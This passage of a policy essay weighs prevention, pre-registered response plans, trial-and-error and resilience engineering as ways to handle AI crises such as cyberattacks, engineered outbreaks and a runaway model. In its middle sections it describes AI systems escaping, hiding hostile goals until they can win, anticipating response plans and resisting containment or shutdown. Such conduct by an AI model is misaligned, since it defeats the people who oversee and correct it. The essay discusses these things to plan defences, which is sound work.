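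Uncertainty about what others will do makes all this worse. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players had to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha attributes this to people investing less when they doubt that others will do their part. Laboratory games are weak evidence about companies and states, but the same doubt could easily discourage a cloud provider from paying for a night shift when no developer has promised to call it.

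Other fields have found partial solutions. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a fixed time, and the nuclear industry has a standard scale for describing accidents. These arrangements took decades to develop, and Mengesha acknowledges that countries' capacity still falls short of what they promised under the health regulations. AI developers and governments may not have that long, and AI incidents are harder to sort into agreed categories.

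### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, a four-step process in which organisations would tell each other before a crisis what they intend to do.

1. An independent technical panel with rotating members chooses a set of scenarios and specifies the harm in each.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan states what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and which resources it has set aside.
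3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests changes.
4. The participants rehearse the scenarios. The panel then updates them with lessons from the drills and from real incidents.

The value comes from comparing the plans. In the case of the runaway model, suppose the cloud provider files a plan to suspend the account once a government agency confirms the danger. The agency plans to confirm the danger once the provider has shared its records, but the provider's lawyers won't release them without a formal order. Each plan looks sensible alone, but together they leave the model running. The authority could spot this deadlock months before it mattered.

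Filing a plan takes little effort, so Mengesha adds incentives to make the promises credible. Good plans could earn a company lighter regulation, access to public computing resources or eligibility for government contracts. A company might also post a bond and lose it if the trigger in its plan occurred and it did nothing. Somebody would have to judge whether the trigger had occurred, which could itself be in dispute. The scenarios could be widely available, with the plans restricted to the organisations that need them.

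Mengesha acknowledges that the registry's panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies or officials might capture the process, and organisations might file impressive plans that they can't carry out. Participants could also mistake a complete set of documents for readiness. A basic registry would need only some scenarios, a reviewer, regular tabletop exercises and willing participants, and it could start in one country or between the United States and Britain. Willing participants may be the hardest to find, because the incentives that created the gap would also keep reluctant companies away. Mengesha argues that even a partial registry would reduce uncertainty among those who join.

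### If no response could succeed

Some people think most of this effort should go into prevention. According to Gruetzemacher, researchers have neglected how to manage a loss of control because they assumed it could not be managed. He associates this assumption with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligent AI.

The argument is that an AI system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would have reason to hide its intentions until it expected to win. It could anticipate how governments might respond, including any published plans. By the time someone declared an emergency, it might no longer depend on computers that people could switch off. Somani and colleagues, who favour preparedness, accept part of this argument and warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant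 resources before anyone detects it. If a response has almost no chance of success, faster officials and better playbooks add almost nothing. On this view, effort should go into making sure that nobody builds such a system before people know how to control it. Preparedness might even do harm if it reassured governments enough to let development continue.

Mengesha concedes much of this argument and accepts that prevention still comes first in expected-value calculations about existential risk. But because most work already goes into prevention, Mengesha expects some additional work to achieve more if it goes into coordination. Without any capacity to respond, a society has to rely on prevention never failing. This is a good reply for crises in which a response can work, but not for an AI system that would defeat every response, because additional money spent on responding would be wasted.

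Gruetzemacher argues that such a case need not stay hopeless, because regaining control depends partly on the world outside the AI system, which people can change beforehand. Even a superintelligent system cannot exceed physical and mathematical limits. Engineers could build robots that stop working without regular authorisation from hardware under human control, and power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no software can override. The system would then have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading people to help it. Gruetzemacher calls hardening infrastructure in advance "resilience", a term that usually means the ability to cope with harm and recover. He also hopes that credible containment would deter a system from trying to take control.

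This reply is worth taking seriously, but Gruetzemacher's examples assume that systems secure today would withstand a superintelligent attacker, which is close to what the other side denies. He acknowledges that the measures need much more technical work, that many may have little effect unless countries adopt them widely, and that it is unclear who could run such a programme. He thinks they would be easier to achieve politically than slowing AI development. That may be true of installing a better off-switch at one power station, but it is harder to believe for every large power station and robot in the world.

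The prevention-first argument is strongest when the threat is an adversarial AI system far more capable than its opponents. It is much weaker for AI-assisted cyberattacks, engineered outbreaks or fabricated videos during a flood, where the adversary is human and a response can still save lives. It also doesn't apply to accidental failures that end when people disconnect the systems, or to limited agents like those that OpenAI halted. The case for preparedness covers all of these, but is weakest for superintelligent adversaries and stolen model weights. Several proposals would help with both prevention and preparedness, including better security for weights, interviews with developers and protection for whistleblowers. The two approaches probably compete less for money than for the few specialists who could work on either.

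In the intermediate case, a model resists control but still depends on computers that people can reach. Gruetzemacher would match the response to the severity of the incident. At the lowest level, staff isolate a system within a single facility. Above that, authorities restrict computing and networks more widely, and as a last resort they shut down critical infrastructure, which could itself harm billions of people. He suggests using a measure only once the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would cause. In the first hours, officials would have to make that comparison without knowing how capable the model was. They could underestimate it and lose their only chance to contain it, or overestimate it and cause a catastrophe through their own response.

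## The case for responding and learning as events unfold

People who favour responding and learning as events unfold argue that we know little about future AI crises, so officials may spend years preparing for one crisis and then face another. They think a society does better to stay rich, well informed and free to experiment, and to correct its mistakes as they appear.

The classic statement of the argument is Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988). Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote about nuclear power, chemicals and biotechnology rather than AI. He compared anticipation, which means predicting particular dangers and acting against them before they cause harm, with resilience, or coping with harm after it appears and recovering from it. He agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience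 was usually better.

### Safety by trial and error

In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued a few days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that people cannot simply choose the safer option, because they often learn only afterwards which option it was. The first models of any machine are unreliable, but people use them, find the faults and fix them, so later users get something safer. If regulators had demanded proof of safety before the first trial, the steam engine would never have survived. Fewer trials also mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay in place.

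Danger and safety also tend to come from the same things. An AI model that finds software flaws for attackers can find them for defenders too, and a rule that keeps it from attackers may also keep it from defenders. *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay on Wildavsky and others, describes another principle, the "rule of sacrifice", under which a system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail. If ten companies try ten kinds of safeguard and three fail, everyone can copy the other seven.

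Anticipation uses up resources on dangers that never come, because people can imagine an unlimited number of harms and only a limited number occur. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, warned that a government could exhaust itself trying to prevent the few disasters that might destroy it. Wildavsky added that small organisations lack the resources to guard against everything, so heavy precautions leave society dependent on a few large ones. If something unexpected then happens, these large organisations all respond in the same way, which is "likely to be as wrong as it is late".

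Wildavsky would put more of the money into general resources. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky list organisational capacity, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication, which people can use against problems nobody foresaw. They note that rich countries are healthier than poor ones, and that American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 22 in 2003. They also cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

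Wealth and safety are linked, but the link is a weaker argument against anticipation than it looks. Short notes that governments probably contributed to these health gains by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory accepted the link on average but not at the margin, citing Utah, which was poorer than Nevada but had much higher life expectancy.

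### When anticipation is the better strategy

Anticipation requires officials to predict the danger and to know a remedy that works. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred it only when officials have a lot of both kinds of knowledge. If they can predict a danger but don't have a good remedy, or the reverse, he wanted more resilience and less anticipation. Acting early in those cases may do more harm than good, and it takes resources away from other ways of keeping people healthy and safe.

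When criminals already exploit a software flaw and the software's maker has published a repair, the threat is predictable and the remedy is known, so every hospital should install the repair today. Fraud with cloned voices is easy to predict, but nobody has a dependable remedy. Technicians can't predict which network will fail, but they know how to restore one from backups, so keeping backups of everything provides resilience. Loss of control over an AI system is hard to predict because experts disagree about which warning signs to watch for, and it lacks a dependable remedy because containment may fail.

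This distinction is a weaker argument against emergency planning than its use in AI debates might suggest. Katzman observes that civil defence planners draw almost the same one, between mitigating a hazard and being able to respond to an emergency. In those terms, a standing response team counts as resilience, even though a government has to hire it before the crisis. Katzman thought a general response capacity might be the more cost-effective choice for unfamiliar technologies.

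Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010) argue in *The Rise of Resilience* that a rapid response depends critically on what a community has already invested in resources, training and skills in working with other organisations. They also report that Wildavsky's book received much praise but inspired little empirical work. This lack of empirical work is a serious weakness in a theory about learning from experience. Short adds that Wildavsky's own examples were selective.

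### What waiting is worth

Waiting can also be valuable because institutions learn more in the meantime, so a later commitment can fit the facts better. Early commitments are often hard to undo. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Adam Thierer, a technology policy researcher at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a similar point about regulation in general. Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites a Deloitte survey that found US agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations.

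An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose a government knows that one AI crisis is coming, and that it is equally likely to be a cyberattack or an escaped model. Each needs its own response team, which costs $10 million and takes six months to set up. The crisis does $100 million of damage with the wrong team or no team, and $20 million with the right one.

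If the government builds one team now, it has an even chance of having picked the right one. Its average total cost, in millions of dollars, is

10 + (0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 100) = 70

If the institution builds both teams, the cost is 20 + 20 = 40. If it waits and gets eight months' warning of which crisis is coming, it builds only the team it needs, and the cost is 10 + 20 = 30, which makes waiting the cheapest choice.

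If the warning time were two months instead of eight, and nothing else changed, a team that takes six months to set up would arrive too late, so the government that waited would suffer the full damage.

| Choice | Eight months' warning | Two months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Build one team now | $70 million | $70 million |
| Build both teams now | $40 million | $40 million |
| Wait | $30 million | $100 million |

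The example assumes that a crisis is certain, which favours preparation. If the chance of a crisis is only 10%, building both teams costs $22 million on average, building one costs $16 million, and waiting costs $10 million, even with the short warning. This is Wildavsky's point about dangers that never come. With two months' warning, waiting is the cheapest choice only if the chance of a crisis is below one in four.

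But the government could also pay to become faster. Suppose it spends $3 million now on vetting staff and agreeing contracts, so that it can set up either team in one month. It can then wait for information even if it gets only two months' warning. This costs $33 million in total if the crisis is certain and $6 million on average if the chance is 10%, less in both cases than any other choice available with two months' warning. The $3 million is a convenient number, and real preparation might cost much more or save less time. Still, a government can build capacity while delaying its commitments.

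Winter and Bullock recommend holding off on restrictive AI rules for now while governments recruit experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and design flexible legal powers. These preparations take years, so governments that start only once the risks are unmistakable will probably miss the period in which a proportionate response is possible, and may then regulate harshly or incompetently.

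They go too far in also wanting governments to spend almost unlimited money on this capacity. They reason that AI may bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, so even a 5% chance of a useful result would justify the cost. But governments have other ways to save lives with the same money, and Wildavsky's objection about wasted resources applies to capacity as well as to rules.

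### What the critics of precaution oppose

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, predicts that solutions will have to be "cobbled together on the fly". He opposes a global AI regulator, bans and pauses on development, and mass surveillance, but not preparation itself. He considers constant communication between governments, developers and other institutions the most important step, and recalls the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up during the Cold War to reduce the risk of nuclear war. That line is a form of coordination capacity that both governments had to install before they needed it. Thierer also discusses committees that would coordinate governments, companies and civil society without regulating them.

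Thierer would let companies experiment with most AI products by default and rely on remedies that apply after harm, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. In February 2025 he testified against an AI bill in Connecticut and co-signed a letter opposing another in Virginia. But he would accept the strictest precautions when the potential harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He thinks autonomous weapons already meet this test and the vast majority of AI technologies do not. An engineered pandemic would meet several of these criteria, so his test allows a good deal of preparation against the worst threats.

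The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has applied Wildavsky's principles to AI more directly. Its article *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024) uses them to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed. It criticises the belief that a government committee can choose the right safety measures, and concludes that open-source AI should be central to safety because it lets parts of the system face risks. The article doesn't discuss the bill's emergency measures, which included a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

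AEI's *The Adaptability Dividend* (2025) favors adaptation over prediction, and opposes surveillance and licensing regimes on the grounds that they would trade liberty for an illusion of safety. It cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, which private companies developed in competitive markets. But it also calls for early warning systems and backup capacity in critical infrastructure, which have to be built in advance.

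The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* focuses on the burdens of extraordinary measures. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those efforts were somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, but AI has no such physical bottleneck. This is a good argument against relying on controls over who can build dangerous AI. It also makes emergency capacity more valuable, because responders will have to deal with whatever gets past those controls.

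Some governments expect their existing cyber, health and police services to cope with an AI crisis. Australia comes close to this position, having decided to handle AI incidents within its general crisis framework. The approach has strong points. A hospital treats infected patients in much the same way whether or not AI helped to design the pathogen, and a cyber team can restore a network whoever broke into it. But governments built these services before they needed them, so their success would be evidence for general preparedness. Judging by the ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, these services also look less suited to loss of control over AI.

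Legal remedies have a narrower use in an emergency. Marchant and Stevens, who write about the governance of emerging technologies, argue that we need measures to limit harm after it occurs, alongside risk analysis and precaution. A court can make a developer pay for the damage an escaped model caused, and that prospect may make developers more careful. But a court can't find copies of the model that are still running. Short also doubts that American liability law has done much to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

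These writers mostly oppose rules that stop people from trying things, and giving a duty officer a list of telephone numbers doesn't do that. They disagree with advocates of preparedness mainly over measures that burden developers before any harm occurs, such as resident inspectors or mandatory triggers for withdrawing a model. Even then, trial and error is better at revealing unknown dangers than at settling who is in charge, which officials can consider before an emergency. After a fire contaminated a state office building in Binghamton, New York, in 1981, more than 20 organisations became involved, and Short recounts how they negotiated at length before three agencies ended up with the responsibility.

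### Which errors people can learn from

To learn from an error, people have to survive it, notice it and trace it to a cause. AI threats meet these conditions unevenly.

| Threat | Can society survive the error? | Will people notice it? | Can they trace the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Usually, unless many essential services fail together | Often, but sometimes late | Often the technical flaw, less often the attacker |
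| False information during a disaster | Yes, though individuals may die | Often | The effect is hard to separate from other causes |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes for a small outbreak; a severe pandemic could kill very many people | Yes, once enough people fall ill | The origin may remain unclear |
| Theft of model weights | It depends on how the thief uses them | Not necessarily | Hard once copies have spread |
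| Escape by a limited AI agent | Yes, in the cases so far | Sometimes only after months | Partly, if the logs survive |
| Escape by a far more capable, hostile system | Perhaps not | Perhaps too late | Perhaps nobody could act on the answer |

Ordinary cyberattacks suit Wildavsky's argument best. They are frequent, most victims recover, and a repair for one victim can protect thousands of others. Even here, the rule of sacrifice works only if the parts fail separately. Short stresses that backups divide a risk only when the failure of one doesn't bring down the others. If hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same AI model, a single flaw could hit them together, before any of them could learn from another's failure.

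The agent incidents of 2026 were survivable. But the false tip in Philadelphia and the breach in Australia stayed undetected or unreported for more than two months, so outsiders couldn't learn from them during that time. Investigators may also struggle to trace the cause of behaviour they can't reproduce. Trial and error therefore works better with monitoring, preserved logs and duties to report, which companies have to put in place beforehand.

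Learning also depends on people being willing to admit mistakes. Short doubts Wildavsky's assumption that companies' short-term interests fit the trial and error that improves safety, and notes that governments also conceal information. Wildavsky's approach also raises a problem of fairness, because he counted total benefits and harms but paid little attention to who benefits and who is harmed. If an AI agent disables a hospital, the patients may gain nothing from the experiment that produced the agent.

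Learning from a crisis requires surviving it, which is the hardest condition to meet. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts much of the criticism of top-down control and wants a future with decentralised experiments. But Toner (2025), in *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong*, points out that catastrophic misuse of AI, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, could end that future. Thierer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's similar view that trial and error is the wrong approach to existential risks, but replies that this doesn't make precaution the right default, because sweeping restrictions could block technologies that reduce other risks. That is a fair objection to a ban on AI research but a poor one to a plan for shutting down an escaped model.

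Wildavsky conceded that some anticipation is necessary. He and Weiner wrote that when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. He also accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He wanted society to guard against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they come.

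These concessions conflict with his scheme when a danger is both unpredictable and irreversible. The scheme recommends resilience against a loss of control that nobody can predict or reliably contain, but the concessions recommend anticipation if nobody could recover from it. Anticipation should take priority in that case, because resilience only helps if recovery is possible. But this exception applies only to a short list of dangers, and people can always imagine more catastrophes to add.

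Choosing that list takes some foresight, though less than a detailed prediction would. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) finds that threats are rarely completely unknown, and that the limited information people usually have is enough to use both risk analysis and resilience. For example, a government may not know who will try to steal a model's weights, or how, but it already knows that it can't get them back once they are stolen.

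## The case for general adaptability over specific plans

Governments can also spend money before a crisis without guessing which crisis will come. Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the mid-2000s, studies how nurses, air traffic controllers and network operators keep working when events don't go to plan. Its researchers want organisations to invest in adaptive capacity, the ability to change how people work in situations that no plan covers, and to rely less on scripts for specific scenarios. Wildavsky also favoured general resources such as wealth and knowledge, but resilience engineers focus more on whether the staff on duty could reorganise their work and would be allowed to do so.

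### Four abilities

In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering*, Erik Hollnagel, a founder of the field, defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after a disturbance and so keep performing as required. This definition is broader than coping with harm and recovering from it, because it includes changes people make before anything goes wrong. Hollnagel divides resilience into four abilities.

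| Ability | Meaning | With the runaway model, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Respond | Change the work to fit the event | The cloud provider's night engineer can suspend an account without waiting for a manager |
| Monitor | Know how things are going now | The AI company checks where its model is running |
| Anticipate | Look ahead to how the event could grow | Staff work out where the copies might rent machines next, and warn those providers |
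| Learn | Change the organisation after the experience | The provider changes the checks it makes on new customers |

*Resilience and Resilience Engineering in Health Care* (Fairbanks, Wears and colleagues, 2014) describes these abilities at a small scale. During a busy shift in an emergency department, a software upgrade froze the automated cabinets that dispense drugs. A patient who was struggling to breathe needed an inhaler. The staff could have treated a cardiac arrest with resuscitation drugs from nearby carts, but the medicine that would prevent one was locked in the cabinet.

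When a hospital department's drug cabinets froze, nurses found an unused inhaler among drugs waiting to go back into stock. Expecting the breakdown to last, they and the pharmacists had two runners carry handwritten orders to the pharmacy and bring back the drugs. This relay kept the department supplied for more than 45 minutes. The hospital later changed the cabinets so that staff could open them if they froze again. Nobody had a plan for this breakdown, but the staff knew where spare drugs might be and had permission to work around the normal procedure.

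### Running out of room

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University, objects to treating resilience as something an organisation has. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, describes it as a set of capabilities for future action. People also use the word for quite different things, which Woods (2015) sorted into four groups in *Four concepts for resilience*. A hospital facing cyberattacks could have any of them without the others:

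- Rebound is a return to normal after a shock. The hospital restores its records from backups within two days.
- Robustness is the ability to absorb the shocks that designers expected. The hospital's defences block every known type of attack.
- Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds what the designers expected. Staff switch to paper and send some patients to a neighbouring hospital.
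- Sustained adaptability belongs to a whole network, whose members can go on adapting as conditions change. The region's hospitals keep revising how they help each other as attackers change their methods.

Woods is most interested in the third meaning, graceful extensibility, which *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) contrasts with rebound and robustness. The theory starts from the fact that every team has limited people, time and equipment, and that sooner or later an event will demand more than the team has. Woods calls this point saturation. A brittle team performs well until saturation and then collapses. A team with graceful extensibility notices that it is running short and finds more capacity while it still has some left. It can rarely do this alone, so its success depends largely on whether neighbouring teams notice the trouble and will give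 up some of their own staff or supplies.

An AI company would therefore have to ask for help while it still seemed to be coping, when asking would be most embarrassing and seem least necessary.

### Three ways to fail

A summary of a 2013 workshop at the National Academies in Washington lists three ways adaptive systems break down. One is decompensation, in which demands grow faster than people can respond, until their capacity to respond is exhausted. Suppose a national cyber team can restore five hospitals' networks a day. If AI-assisted attackers disable four a day, the team looks fully in control. If they disable eight, the backlog grows by three a day, and after ten days 30 hospitals are waiting and the team has had no rest.

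*Minding the Gaps*, by Nemeth, Wears and colleagues, describes a similar case in an emergency department that began an evening shift with 43 admitted patients waiting for beds elsewhere in the hospital. Six critically ill people then arrived over about four hours. The stretchers ran out, patients sat in chairs, and doctors treated only life-threatening illness. Staff called it "free fall" because they no longer knew how many patients they had or what was wrong with them. They regained control about seven hours after the shift began, apparently without harming anyone.

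Responders can also work at cross-purposes, each doing something sensible that makes the overall response worse. If the cloud provider deletes the runaway model's account to protect its other customers, it may destroy the records the AI company needs to find the remaining copies. Police in another country may want to leave a copy running so they can trace its contacts.

The third kind of failure is to keep doing what used to work. A cyber team that has always stopped intruders by isolating the infected computer may do the same with an AI agent, and do it again when the agent reappears. If the agent is using stolen passwords to log in to other services, the team can successfully isolate each computer without ending the incident. More staff wouldn't help. Somebody has to notice that the team has misunderstood the problem, which is hard for people who are busy and seem to be succeeding.

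### Four hospitals after an explosion

On the evening of 27 June 2015, cornstarch powder exploded at a water park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan, and injured 499 people. Their burns covered 44% of the body on average, and within six hours they had reached 36 hospitals. *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2021), the most detailed field study of adaptation under pressure, reconstructs that night at four of those hospitals from admission logs and interviews with 34 staff.

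| Hospital | Emergency beds | Patients already there | Burn patients received | Peak number of patients | Average rise per 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial (Tamsui) | 32 | 43 | 60 | 88 | 5 |
| Taipei Hospital | 23 | 17 | 30 | 35 | 3 |
| Wan Fang | 30 | 26 | 15 | 37 | 2.75 |
| Shuang Ho | 38 | 27 | 13 | 35 | 1.33 |

Mackay Memorial was the closest of the four to the water park. Its first burn patient arrived 35 minutes after the explosion, before there was clear news of it. After treating two severe cases, staff sounded the alarm specified in the hospital's emergency plan to summon colleagues in the building. They moved other patients a few at a time to make space, until the department was gridlocked. A manager who arrived about 50 minutes after the first wave removed the waiting-room chairs, restricted who could enter, and had staff identify each burn patient with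 a sheet of paper hung on the drip stand. People with lighter burns rinsed their own wounds in shower rooms. A young doctor from another department realised that the hospital would run out of burn ointment and ordered more from suppliers.

Taipei Hospital had no burn specialists, its only plastic surgeon was away, and it had never handled an incident with more than 15 patients. But its vice-president saw an early news report and phoned the emergency and surgical managers before the official call came. The director of surgery took charge, nurses learned burn care on the spot, and one of them went back to her intensive care unit to fetch ointment.

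The other two hospitals had more warning. Officials told Wan Fang to expect a busload of people with mild burns, so staff prepared the lobby. Instead, fewer patients arrived, they came by ambulance, and some had severe burns. Shuang Ho had enough space and time to follow more of the standard procedures.

Chuang and colleagues identified 19 kinds of adaptation, including one they took from earlier studies of two other hospitals. Most came from individual initiative and adjustments to regular protocols, and fewer came from a mass-casualty plan staff had practised. Only 15 of the 499 victims died, which the researchers call remarkable by international standards.

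Improvisation also had drawbacks. Mackay Memorial received 60 burn patients but registered only 44. All four hospitals had duplicate or missing patient identities, and the casualty list was incomplete, a problem for families looking for someone. Staff at Mackay Memorial saved time by putting off treatment with ointment, which contributed to the later shortage.

The study is good evidence that a plan alone did not make these hospitals ready. It is weaker evidence that adaptability saved lives, because it does not compare them with hospitals that followed a better plan, and the victims were young, averaging 23. The interviews took place at least 18 months later, and Woods was helping to test an idea he had developed himself. The worst overload lasted only about five hours. Chuang and colleagues warn that a longer emergency might have exhausted the staff, and they want hospitals to use the findings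 to write better plans, not to abandon planning.

*Taking Things in One's Stride*, by Richard Cook and Christopher Nemeth, describes an earlier case that helps explain where this kind of skill comes from. A suicide bombing on a bus caused more than 50 casualties. At one of the hospitals that received them, senior clinicians treated patients in the triage area, staff came to help without waiting for a call, and everyone dropped most of the paperwork. The hospital was back to normal within hours. But as Fairbanks and colleagues point out, it had dealt with similar attacks over the previous two years. Its staff were adaptable partly because they had practised on nearly the same event, and no government has had that much practice with AI crises.

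### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to whole societies. Most safeguards for advanced AI change the model or limit who can use it. Bernardi and colleagues expect this to get harder as training becomes cheaper and more developers can build dangerous models, so they ask what society could change if it took the models as given. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter version for general readers, compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing, because of changes such as seat belts, speed limits and shifting attitudes to drink-driving.

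"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides measures by when they take effect. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or more costly, defence prevents the initial harm from that use, and remedy limits the damage that follows. For AI-assisted attacks on essential services, avoidance could include international agreements to prosecute attackers, and defence could include AI tools that find and repair software flaws before attackers exploit them. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

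Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They would fund research that measures AI capabilities and risks, defensive AI systems, and teams that probe society for weak points as security testers probe software. They also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a model available gradually. They classify this as a restriction on the model's spread rather than an adaptation, but include it because it gives everyone else time to adapt. They concede that time may be short. Society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after people understood them, and some harms from AI may be irreversible.

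Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar conclusion from a different forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades because organisations and institutions change slowly. They recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. But slow adoption by businesses gives little protection against misuse, as they acknowledge in their 2026 essay for the institute, or against a runaway model, because neither an attacker nor such a model would have to wait for anyone to reorganise.

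The 2026 essay compares resilience with "extraordinary" interventions, which can act on harms that people expect but haven't yet seen, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypass normal democratic processes. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger justification for those that have more of these features.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience comes from cybersecurity. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders adopted them too, and had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. The early years of the internet were still painful, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Kapoor and Narayanan would now pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and for rewards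 to experts who report flaws in those institutions' systems. Against biological attacks, they would fund better screening of DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to get past these controls. They think resilience gets too little attention, partly because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, while the executive branch can restrict AI companies on its own.

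The cybersecurity record doesn't transfer easily to pathogens, because a software company can send out a repair overnight, but nobody can do that for a human immune system. It applies even less to an AI system that resists control.

Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, expects frequent accidents that fall short of catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he borrows the idea of "normal accidents" from Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems will sometimes combine in unforeseen ways and spread before anyone can stop them. AI agents make these systems faster and less predictable.

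Jackson's proposals are the most practical of the three. Companies would limit how fast an agent can act, so that if it started ordering thousands of parts by mistake, it would be stopped after the first few. Infrastructure operators would keep manual controls and other ways to run without AI, even though these cost money to maintain. Data centres would develop ways to shut down one customer's system without affecting the rest, so that stopping a runaway model wouldn't also shut down a clinic's booking system on the same hardware. Local emergency managers would get to know the companies using AI in their area, keep backup communications and rehearse AI incidents.

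Most of these measures work regardless of who caused the incident, which is an advantage because participants in RAND's earlier exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. But several, such as the selective shutdown, are also specific preparations for AI. In practice this position overlaps with capability-based planning and differs mainly in how people train. Advocates of adaptability would spend less time rehearsing the expected sequence of events and more time practicing what to do when events unfold differently.

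### Measuring it, keeping it and being allowed to use it

A finance ministry could reasonably ask how much adaptive capacity it would get for its money, and nobody could give it a good answer. Fairbanks and colleagues admit that researchers can't yet reliably gauge how much resilience a system has, or how it changes over time. *“Recovering, not recovered”*, a study of a hospital after Nepal's 2015 earthquake, calls the concept of adaptive capacity vaguely defined. The Taiwanese study did produce a number, the last column in the table above:

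(peak number of patients − patients already there) ÷ number of 15-minute periods until the peak

For Mackay Memorial, this is (88 − 43) ÷ 9 = 5. It measures how fast the burden grew, but not how well the hospital could bear it.

A government could measure adaptability more roughly by counting how many of its specialists can do a colleague's job, or by calling a cloud provider at 3 a.m. and timing how long it takes to reach an engineer. Nemeth and colleagues describe attempts to track where staff are inventing workarounds, which can reveal strain that managers haven't noticed. These measures don't produce an overall resilience score, but plans are also hard to assess, because finishing one doesn't show that anyone can carry it out.

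Spare capacity is also an obvious target for cuts, because extra staff and stock look like waste in a quiet year. Nemeth and colleagues compare cutting them to pollution, since the budget benefits now and someone else bears the consequences later. The problem is worse when crises are rare. Emergency departments stay adaptable because something goes wrong every week, while organisations that seldom face surprises lose both the ability to adapt and the belief that it is worth funding.

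The best way to justify spare capacity is to give it ordinary work. Engineers who would trace an escaped model can spend normal weeks investigating smaller failures of AI agents, and stronger outbreak monitoring also helps against natural diseases. Jackson adds the commercial argument that companies and countries that lose less to AI accidents will keep more of AI's benefits. That should persuade some of them to invest, but Jackson also notes that a company may hesitate if a less careful neighbour's failure could still harm it.

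The hardest objection is that adaptability doesn't create legal authority. The Taiwanese staff were rearranging their own departments and treating their own patients, so they could change almost anything without asking a court. An official facing the runaway model would need to give orders to a company. Jackson points out that responders clearly have the authority to cut power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre because they suspect an agent inside is disrupting the local grid is much more complicated. Jackson wants officials to check their powers beforehand, so they aren't negotiating while the damage spreads.

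Governments can act quickly when they have the power to. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled them for every customer, not only the foreign nationals the order named.

Advocates of adaptability can reply that a legislature could grant powers by function, such as the power to suspend a computer system that endangers life, without listing scenarios. Officials would have room to adapt, but the legislature would still have settled their authority in advance. Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria also favor settling it in advance. An order to shut down machines would burden innocent customers whether officials wrote it before or during a crisis, but a power that a legislature had already debated and limited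 would at least not bypass the normal democratic process.

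## What high-reliability organisations show

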